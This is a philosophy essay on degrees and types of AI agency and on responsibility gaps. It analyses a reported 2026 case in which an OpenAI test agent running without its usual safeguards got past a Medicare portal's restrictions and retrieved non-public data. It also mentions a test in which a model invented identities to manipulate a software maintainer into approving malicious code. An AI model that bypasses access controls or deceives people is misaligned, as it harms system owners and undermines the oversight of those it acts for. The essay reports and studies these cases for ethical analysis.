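- *Planning*: a system must have learned that some steps are useful for reaching later goals. It scores higher the further ahead it can plan.
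- *Acting for reasons*, which Dung calls intentionality: it is enough for this that a system has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, and then endorse or revise them. He assumes, controversially, that it need not be conscious.

Goal-directedness is a condition for the other four, which are independent of one another. A robot that moved at random might start itself and knock things over, but it wouldn't be an agent. Dung says that ChatGPT, considered as a plain chatbot, has neither autonomy nor efficacy, because it waits for a prompt and then only produces text.

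On this account we can't always say which of two systems has more agency. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the scores of systems *A* and *B* on dimension *i*, then

$$A \succ B \iff a_i \ge b_i \text{ for every } i, \text{ and } a_j > b_j \text{ for some } j.$$

*A* has more agency than *B* if it does at least as well on every dimension and better on at least one. A bacterium starts its own activity but can't plan, while a program that repairs software may be able to plan but not start its own activity. If so, neither has more agency than the other, and they can only be ranked on a particular dimension.

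### Degree and type

Profiles are also becoming a popular guide to regulation. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel describe systems by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and argue that different profiles call for different kinds of oversight. Fourie thinks that such a profile shows how much agency a system has in various respects, but not what *type* of agency it is.

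His typology, published in August 2026, has three dimensions with two values each. Agency is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which makes eight combinations:

- Three are *conventional*: an adult human as a moral agent, an adult human as a legal agent, and a corporation as a legal agent.
- Three are *contested*: a people or nation as a moral agent, a people or nation as a legal agent, and a corporation as a moral agent.
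- Two are *controversial*: an individual non-human, such as an AI system, as a legal agent or as a moral agent.

Fourie separates legal from moral agency and can therefore ask whether an AI system could be a legal agent without being a moral one. Legal agency is the ability to create, change or end rights and duties by acting, and a corporation can have it without a conscience.

Fourie thinks the question of legal agency may become pressing when we can't trace a system's actions back to a particular human decision. He mentions a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 looked up people who maintained a piece of software, invented several identities and tried to manipulate a maintainer into approving malicious code. He would treat legal agency for such systems as a possible addition to the responsibility of developers and owners,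 not a replacement for it.

The typology helps separate questions that people tend to confuse, but some cases are hard to place. It isn't clear whether a thousand copies of one model, working on the same task, are an individual or a collective. The typology also doesn't show who is acting for whom. An author and her literary agent fall under the same one of the eight combinations, as individual human legal agents, even though the agent works for the author.

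### A thermostat, an autopilot and a coding agent

We can see what the different schemes contribute by applying them to the same three systems: an ordinary household thermostat, a conventional autopilot on an airliner with two pilots in the cockpit, and a coding agent that runs on a language model. A developer has asked the coding agent to repair the payment page of an online shop. It reads the files, edits them and runs tests until the page works.

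Unless the text says otherwise, the placements in the table are the author's judgement, and readers could reasonably dispute several of them. The first row uses Moor's classes, the next five use Dung's dimensions, and the last four use Johnson and Noorman's three senses, with the two parts of autonomy in separate rows.

| | Thermostat | Autopilot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of ethical agent | Ethical impact | Implicit | Implicit, and explicit in some cases |
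| Goal-directedness | Minimal: holds a temperature | Minimal: holds a course in gusts | Higher: finds ways round obstacles |
| Autonomy | Minimal: starts the heating but learns nothing | Minimal: adjusts the controls but learns nothing | Mixed: waits for a request but relies on learning |
| Efficacy | High: nobody supervises it | Low: pilots supervise it | Low: acts on software, often under supervision |
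| Planning | None | None | Substantial |
| Acting for reasons | None | None | Disputed |
| Causal agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Surrogate agency | Yes, for the household | Yes, for the crew and the airline | Yes, for the developer |
| Operational autonomy | Yes | Yes, once engaged | Yes, between instructions |
| Moral autonomy | No | No | Not shown |

The autopilot gets no score for planning, even though it may follow a nine-hour route, because Dung counts only planning that depends on what the system has learned. The coding agent is an explicit ethical agent only where its model passes the kind of test described for the nurse's question. For example, it might detect that a change it was about to make would expose customers' card numbers, and choose a slower repair for that reason.

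The oddest entry is the thermostat's high score for efficacy. Dung says that a system has high efficacy if it acts successfully on the physical world without human assistance or monitoring. Taken literally, this definition ranks the thermostat above the autopilot on efficacy. It also ranks the thermostat above the coding agent on that dimension, so the coding agent doesn't have more agency overall. And if both pilots left the cockpit, the autopilot's efficacy would rise from low to high without any change in the autopilot.

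Dung could avoid this by asking whether a system *needs* supervision, as he puts it elsewhere in the same passage. An autopilot that could manage by itself would then score high on efficacy even with two pilots watching. That would be an improvement, because efficacy would again depend on what the system can do.

### Whether profiles can replace the three senses

The last four rows of the table are much less informative than the five above them, because all three systems have causal agency, surrogate agency and operational autonomy, and none has been shown to have moral autonomy. For some purposes, then, we no longer need Johnson and Noorman's three senses. An engineer who wants to know what could go wrong with the coding agent will learn more from its profile than from knowing that it has effects. Operational autonomy also comes in degrees, and the levels engineers already use for AI agents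 describe it better than a yes or a no.

Surrogate agency is different because it is a relation between an artefact and a principal. If the shop's owner sells the business and the coding agent carries on working for the new owner, the agent has a new principal but the same profile. If a rival steals a copy of the agent and uses it on his own website, the two copies have the same capacities but act for different people, and a change that one owner would welcome might be a disaster for the other.

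A higher score doesn't make something more of a surrogate, either, since a thermostat acts on someone's behalf and a cat doesn't.

Moral autonomy depends on capacities, and a high score for acting for reasons would be evidence of it. But Dung explicitly sets moral agency aside, because agency in general doesn't require acting on *moral* reasons. A being could score highest on all five dimensions without being a moral agent, because it could plan for decades, reflect on its reasons and endorse them, and still lack any idea of right and wrong.

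For Johnson and Noorman, moral autonomy also carries a status that includes responsibility and certain rights. Dung observes that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, lack efficacy although they score high on everything else. Nobody would conclude that they have less right to refuse an operation. Similarly, showing that a robot would choose well doesn't show that it has the right to choose. In Moor's example, a robot might be perfectly able to decide what someone should have for her next meal, but she could justifiably prefer to decide for herself.

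Defenders of profiles can reasonably reply that a profile can include relations. Czyszczoń has already proposed extending Moor's classes with a relational dimension, so that regulators also consider how accountability is spread among people and machines. A profile of the coding agent could list the owner of the shop as its principal. Defenders can also argue that status depends entirely on capacities. We hold adults responsible and not small children because adults can do things that small children can't. If two beings had exactly the same capacities, it would be arbitrary to blame one and excuse the other, so a sufficiently detailed profile should contain everything we need to know about moral autonomy.

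The point about status is largely right. Treating two beings differently would be hard to defend if they had the same history and capacities. But the profile doesn't specify which capacities matter for responsibility, or how much of each is enough. A careful planner and an impulsive person may be equally to blame for stealing a car, although their scores for planning are very different. To explain why that difference doesn't matter, we need an account of responsibility, which is what the debate over moral autonomy is about.

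The reply about relations succeeds too, but a profile with an entry for the principal still includes surrogate agency under another name. The defender may not mind, since she can now describe everything in one place. We should keep that entry apart from the others, however, because people need it for different purposes. Before the shop's owner lets the coding agent change the payment page, she needs to know how well it plans and how closely someone should supervise it, while a customer whose card is charged twice wants to know whom it was working for.

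## Who answers for the harm

If an online shop's coding agent charges a customer twice, the shop can refund her, and she may not care what kind of agent made the mistake. It is harder to say who should answer when an AI agent does something nobody asked for. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, faced this question in 2026, after one of its agents opened non-public files on an Australian government website. By then philosophers had debated for more than twenty years whether machines can do harm that is nobody's fault.

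### An agent on the Medicare portal

In June 2026, as part of an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what happened next, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, which researchers use to look up figures such as spending. It got past the portal's restrictions and retrieved both public and non-public data.

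The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the company said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after looking back through billions of test and training runs. The company told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It emailed an address that the public can use to report security problems, and nobody at the agency noticed the message until the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard eight days after that. At a press conference on 24 September, Anthony Albanese told Australians that an AI agent had "infiltrated" a government website (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*,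 2026).

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he called the company's response "not good enough" and said it should have told those affected much sooner. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He also agreed that Services Australia might not have discovered the breach without the company's email. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had said that the agent's contact with three other government websites looked entirely normal. By the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state websites.

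People can therefore complain about both what the agent did on 19 June and what OpenAI's employees did afterwards. The delay raises no question about machine agency, because by mid-August people at OpenAI knew what had happened and chose when to write and to whom. The break-in is more puzzling, because OpenAI says its models "took actions we did not intend", in a statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

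### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper about machines that learn. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict its behaviour and control it.
2. A machine that learns acts on rules that no human wrote, so its makers and operators cannot fully predict or control it.
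3. They are therefore not responsible for everything it does.
4. The machine is not responsible either, because it is not a moral agent.
5. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the responsibility gap as a matter of degree. As computers become more complex and people can intervene less directly in what the computers do, we can less reasonably hold people responsible.

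Much depends on how precise a prediction has to be. If your dog has bitten two postmen and you let it out again, you are to blame when it bites a third, even though you couldn't have said which day it would happen. The same is true of software that people run on a large scale. If each run of an agent has a probability *p* of ending in a break-in, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one break-in over *N* runs is

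$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

Suppose the chance *p* that a run leads to a break-in is one in ten million, and a company carries out a billion runs. Nobody could predict which runs would lead to one, but the company should expect about a hundred break-ins, and the chance of having none is practically zero. These figures are invented, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the real rate. But OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and Information Age reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about incidents involving its agents.

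This reply to Matthias works only if the company knew, or should have known, that such break-ins could happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an experimental worm (a program that copies itself) onto the internet, where it spread much faster than he had expected. Hardly anyone had experience with worms at the time, so Batya Friedman asked whether he had really been negligent, but nobody could use inexperience as an excuse today.

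OpenAI could make a similar excuse for June 2026, since it learned the scale of the problem only a few weeks later, when its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. But the agent on the Medicare portal was running without the usual safeguards. If OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models, someone there has presumably thought about what a model might do without them. Inexperience also soon stops being an excuse, so a responsibility gap that depends on it will close as companies learn what their agents do.

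### Sparrow's three candidates

Robert Sparrow made a related argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an aircraft under the control of an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. If a human pilot did this, we would charge her with a war crime. Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly answer for what the aircraft did:

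1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot, because an autonomous weapon may make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged, and they may have warned the army about this.
3. The commander cannot, because her orders do not determine which targets the weapon chooses.
4. The machine cannot, because it cannot suffer, and so nobody can punish it.
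5. Armies should therefore not use such weapons.

Tollon, who used the drone example to reply to Sparrow, thinks Sparrow infers responsibility from autonomy too quickly. On Tollon's reading, Sparrow would hold any autonomous system morally responsible for the harm it did, without asking whether the system was also adaptable in Floridi and Sanders's sense.

But Sparrow concludes that the machine is not responsible. He also means much more by "autonomy" than Tollon's drone has. The drone only flies to the location that someone entered. For Sparrow, an autonomous agent's actions originate in the agent and reflect its own ends, and a fully autonomous agent has in some sense chosen those ends. This is close to moral autonomy, which most philosophers would agree goes together with responsibility. Tollon acknowledges in a footnote that Sparrow is agnostic about whether machines can be fully autonomous.

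Tollon is right to be suspicious, though, because Sparrow needs the weapon to be autonomous enough to excuse the people around it but not autonomous enough to take the blame itself. Sparrow defended this middle position by comparing the weapon to a child soldier. Officers can't fully control what a child with a rifle does, but the child is too young to be fully responsible. The comparison shows that such a position is possible, but we do blame officers who send children to fight, including for the deaths that follow. If deploying an uncontrollable weapon is wrong for similar reasons, the person who deploys it has to answer for what it does.

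The argument is also weak when applied to a machine that has only operational autonomy. A commander who fires an inaccurate shell can't predict where it will land, but she is responsible for taking the risk. To excuse OpenAI as Sparrow excuses the programmers, we would need to show that the agent's decision to enter the portal was its own in a sense that a shell's path is not.

### Machines as junior partners

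Sven Nyholm (2017) argues that writers who worry about responsibility gaps have misunderstood the kind of agency machines have. He accepts that self-driving cars and military robots are fairly sophisticated agents, since they pursue goals and adjust to their surroundings. But he argues that they do not act on their own, because people start them, supervise them and can stop them. He describes what they do as a collaboration in which the machine is the junior partner, and concludes that we should work out who is responsible by asking who is in charge.

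In *Oliver Twist*, the burglar Bill Sikes pushes Oliver through a small window and orders him to open the front door. Oliver has the harder job, and Sikes can't see what Oliver is doing once he is in the house. Even so, nobody would conclude that neither of them was responsible for the burglary.

Nyholm's account suits a car whose driver is watching the road. It suits the Medicare case less well, because for almost two months nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed what the agent was doing. A senior partner who neglects to supervise still seems to be the senior partner, and to be answerable for the neglect as well. But "collaboration" also suggests a shared aim, and OpenAI did not share the agent's aim of opening restricted files. OpenAI is less like Sikes, who wanted the door open, than like someone who sends a boy to buy bread and learns that he climbed into the bakery at night. We would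 blame that person mainly for not having found out what the boy was like or told him what he mustn't do.

Nyholm also thinks people have less reason than they suppose to worry about what John Danaher called a "retribution gap". Tollon explains that in such a case people strongly want to punish somebody for what a machine did, but no human is an appropriate target. After the Medicare breach in Australia, people quickly found a target. Information Age published an article titled *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026).

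### Gaps that people choose to leave

In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), Johnson argues that complex technology doesn't produce responsibility gaps by itself. People decide what to build and who has to answer for it. If nobody is responsible for what a machine does, this is because manufacturers, governments and users have accepted it on those terms when they could have refused.

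Australia provides some evidence for her view. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they could decide whether to tell anyone about a breach, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The lack of a duty to report had nothing to do with how the agent worked. Parliament could have required companies to report breaches before this one happened, and both companies said they would welcome such a requirement.

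On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. Albanese promised compulsory reporting and a regulator that can impose significant penalties, and the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. The recommendations are more cautious than the announcement, and one quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is only to "consider" compulsory, time-limited reporting. The government released the recommendations without the review's findings, so the public can't check what the reviewers thought had gone wrong or who was at fault.

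The review also suggested a criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI model from causing certain kinds of harm. Australia already has a similar offence for bribery. If an employee or other associate bribes a foreign official for a company's benefit, the company can be guilty even if its directors didn't know, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A similar law for AI would avoid Matthias's problem, because prosecutors could prove that the model caused the harm without having to show that anyone predicted it. The company would then have to prove that it had taken proper precautions.

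The need for such a law depends partly on whether the agent's entry was already illegal. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the breach broke no current law. But it also reports that the Australian Federal Police had not started an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so they had not ruled one out. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* notes that Australian law already prohibits computer intrusions. These offences are probably hard to apply here because they usually require a person who intended the access. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they didn't know the computer was loaded, which is how we already treat people who are careless with guns.

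Johnson's argument is convincing about legal responsibility, which a parliament can assign to anyone it likes. It is less convincing about blame, because a law can make a company pay for harm without making the company guilty of anything. If OpenAI had taken every reasonable precaution and the agent had still broken in, Parliament could require the company to compensate Services Australia, but blaming the engineers would still be unfair.

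### Whether every harm needs a culprit

Some philosophers respond that when everyone has been careful enough, there is no gap to fill. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued against Sparrow in 2016 that the important moral question about autonomous weapons is how they distribute risk. Regulators could set a reliability standard for these weapons. If a weapon falls short of it, the people who made or approved the weapon are at fault. If it meets the standard and still kills someone wrongly, perhaps nobody is to blame, as when a well-built bridge collapses in an extraordinary storm.

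Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that holding someone responsible includes several practices, such as demanding an explanation and imposing a sanction, and that these are flexible enough to deal with new technology. If one doesn't suit a case, another may. For example, we could demand an explanation from an engineer whom it would be unfair to punish.

Simpson and Müller agree with Matthias that a machine can kill someone without anybody being to blame, but they deny that blame is called for. Their comparison with bridges is reasonable where there is an agreed standard and someone has checked that the machine meets it. It doesn't yet apply to AI agents, because no standard specified how often an agent could acceptably break into a government website during a test. Without one, it is hard to say whether the Medicare breach resulted from carelessness or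 was an accident that careful people could not have prevented.

### Making the whole system the agent

Responsibility for harm is sometimes hard to assign because many people contributed to it, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. In the 1980s a computer-controlled radiation machine called Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to the deaths of three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface, exaggerated claims about reliability, and poor investigation of the earlier accidents. One operator had become so used to cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them. Perhaps none of these faults would have killed anyone without the others.

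AI systems involve even more hands. Fritz, Brandt and colleagues, in *Moral agency without responsibility?*, discuss a program that Amazon developed to rate job applicants. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and Amazon eventually abandoned it. They list eight candidates for responsibility when a system of this kind harms someone:

- the AI system itself
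- the users, who may have to rely on a program they don't understand
- the managers who decided to introduce it
- the organization
- the data scientists who trained it
- the people whose past decisions became training data, often without their knowledge
- the software engineers, who couldn't foresee how it would behave after training
- the developers of the general-purpose algorithm

One response is that the agent is the whole sociotechnical system. Johnson and Noorman feared that responsibility would then be "everywhere and nowhere", and their gun example helps to explain why. When a man shoots his neighbour dead, the system made up of him, his gun, the shop that sold it and everyone else involved can't apologize or go to prison. If we want anyone to answer for the death, we have to divide the responsibility among the system's members.

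Dividing the blame equally would be absurd. A shopkeeper who checked the man's licence is less to blame than one who sold him the gun after hearing him threaten his neighbour. To distinguish them, we have to ask what each shopkeeper knew and could have done, and we would have asked the same questions if we had never called the system an agent. The proposal therefore doesn't help us assign blame. It is more useful for preventing the next shooting, because that may depend on how shops check licences and on gun storage laws. But Brey's moral factors already let us study these influences without calling anything but the man a moral agent.

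Some groups can answer for what they do. OpenAI makes decisions through its officers, has money to pay for damage, and can send someone to a parliamentary committee. In late September it apologized for the breach and announced an Australian task force to prevent future attacks (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). A system made up of OpenAI, its agent, the Medicare portal and Services Australia has no officers or bank account of its own. So we can blame a company for an action without blaming any one employee, but only because the company is organized in a way that most sociotechnical systems are not.

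Floridi proposes a different way to deal with the problem of many hands. He points out that the morally neutral actions of several people can combine to cause harm. He therefore recommends starting from the person harmed and working back to everyone who was causally accountable, whatever they intended. The aim is to change their behaviour so that the harm doesn't happen again. The account can include artificial agents if they meet the three criteria from his work with Sanders.

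This is a good method for investigating accidents. In the Therac-25 case, investigators using it would recommend changes to the software, the interface and the way the manufacturer investigated complaints, without waiting for a court to decide who was most at fault. In the Medicare breach, they would require changes at Services Australia as well as OpenAI, because the portal was an old system with weaknesses nobody had fixed. The minister responsible for the portal asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform.

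But the method doesn't distinguish enough between contributing to a harm and being wronged by it. At the October hearing, Kwon suggested that Australian organizations should invest more in protecting their websites. This was sensible, because other people may send agents to break in on purpose. Similarly, if a man's dog gets into your garden and damages it, he may be right that you need a higher fence, but that doesn't make you jointly responsible for the damage.

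### Keeping the word for human beings

Fritz and colleagues recommend calling only human beings agents or moral agents. They accept that computers have morally important effects and that these effects are hard to trace, but they object to describing computers and people with the same vocabulary. They think an accurate account needs different words for the people and things involved, the ways each of them causes something, and the relations between them. They criticize Floridi, Johnson and Verbeek, whose approaches differ, for tending to treat what computers do as a form of agency.

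If we describe the Amazon program as an artificial agent that discriminated against women, we may think we have found the culprit. We are more likely to ask where the program learned its behavior, and why nobody noticed sooner, if we say that it lowered the scores of résumés containing a certain word. Johnson and Noorman gave a similar warning about refrigerators. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Johnson also objected in 2006 that treating computers as independent moral agents leaves unsettled who should make amends.

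The word "agent" may not have this effect by itself. Reporters and politicians in Australia used it constantly and still blamed OpenAI. VicNews used it in a headline with the question that Fritz and colleagues want people to ask: *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026). "Rogue" seems more likely to mislead. The prime minister's media release, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, described "a rogue AI agent", which suggests that the agent had stopped working for the company.

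The proposal would also deprive us of a useful sense of the word "agent". If someone tells you that he is an agent, you can ask whose agent he is. The phrase "OpenAI's agent" names the principal. Replacing it with "an autonomous system" would avoid implying that the machine is a person, but it would also remove the reference to a principal. Fritz and colleagues' advice is better for accident reports than for ordinary speech, because an investigator needs to say separately what each person and each program did.

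### How people divide the blame

Researchers can test whether people blame machines instead of human beings. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha report three studies with a total of 1,153 participants. They examined how much people blamed an AI system, its designers and its users when the system caused harm, and what increased or reduced that blame.

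Considerations of fairness and harmfulness led participants to blame designers and users more, but had little or no effect on how they judged the AI system. Whether the system could explain its decisions did not affect how much they blamed any of the three. How much participants blamed the system depended on whether they thought it was appropriate to blame a machine at all.

These results suggest that people who blame a machine aren't simply moving blame away from its makers. If they were treating the machine like a person, we would expect them to blame it more for worse harm. The results also give companies reason to doubt that adding explanations to their products will protect them from blame. But people may react differently in a study than they do when they have lost money or a job.

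The studies didn't test Fritz and colleagues' claim about vocabulary. Researchers could test it by describing the same break-in to two groups, using the word "agent" in one description and "program" in the other, and comparing how much each group blames the company. Even a clear result would only show where people place blame, and they might all be placing it wrongly.

### The Medicare breach in each sense

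The agent was one *cause* among several. OpenAI set it to work, it got past a restriction, and a weakness in an old website let it through. This is the most useful description for an engineer who has to repair the portal. But everyone who made a difference to what happened has causal agency, including the people who built the portal years ago, so causal agency can't explain why OpenAI owed Services Australia an apology and not the other way round.

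As a *surrogate*, the agent was working for OpenAI. The designer and the user in Johnson's triad are often different people with different aims, but here OpenAI had both built the agent and given it the task. OpenAI therefore couldn't blame a customer for a bad instruction or a supplier for a bad product. The surrogate sense also explains why the entry was unauthorized. OpenAI had no right to open the files itself, so it couldn't have given its agent permission to open them.

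Treating the system as an agent in the surrogate sense obscures the possibility that nobody wanted the information. People who send an agent to find something out usually look at what it finds, and may ask for the source. But OpenAI set the question about medical spending as part of a test, and may have needed to know only whether the agent could answer it. In that case, nobody had much reason to ask how the agent had found the figures.

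*Operational autonomy* explains why nobody stopped the agent at the time. It points to the people who decided how closely to supervise it and whether to run it without the usual safeguards. But an agent that nobody is controlling does not necessarily have its own aims. Marles said the agent tried to "scale the fence" after the portal refused it access, and Albanese said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Both descriptions could fit a burglar or an employee who is too eager to finish the job her manager gave her. The employee is the closer comparison, because the agent was still trying to answer OpenAI's question.

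*Functional agency* depends on the observer's level of abstraction. Security staff who read the portal's records might see a request, a refusal and then a different approach, so to them the agent would seem to learn from the refusal. This explains why such an agent is more dangerous than a program that gives up or repeats the same request. On Floridi and Sanders's account, the agent is accountable as the source of the breach, and the right response is to modify or delete it. In practice OpenAI would have to do this, since only the company can. But an account based only on the agent's behaviour leaves out the 83 days that passed before OpenAI told Services Australia.

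Only *moral autonomy* would make the agent itself a fitting target of blame. Anyone claiming that the agent has it would have to show that the agent could treat the refusal as a reason to stop, and not just as an obstacle to getting the answer. Researchers could test this by giving the same model two versions of a task, one in which a page fails to load because of a fault and one in which the site's owner has made the page private. If the model tried another route only when there was a fault, this would be some evidence that it could recognize a refusal and respect it. That result would also make OpenAI look worse, because it would suggest that a clear instruction not to enter restricted areas could have prevented the breach.
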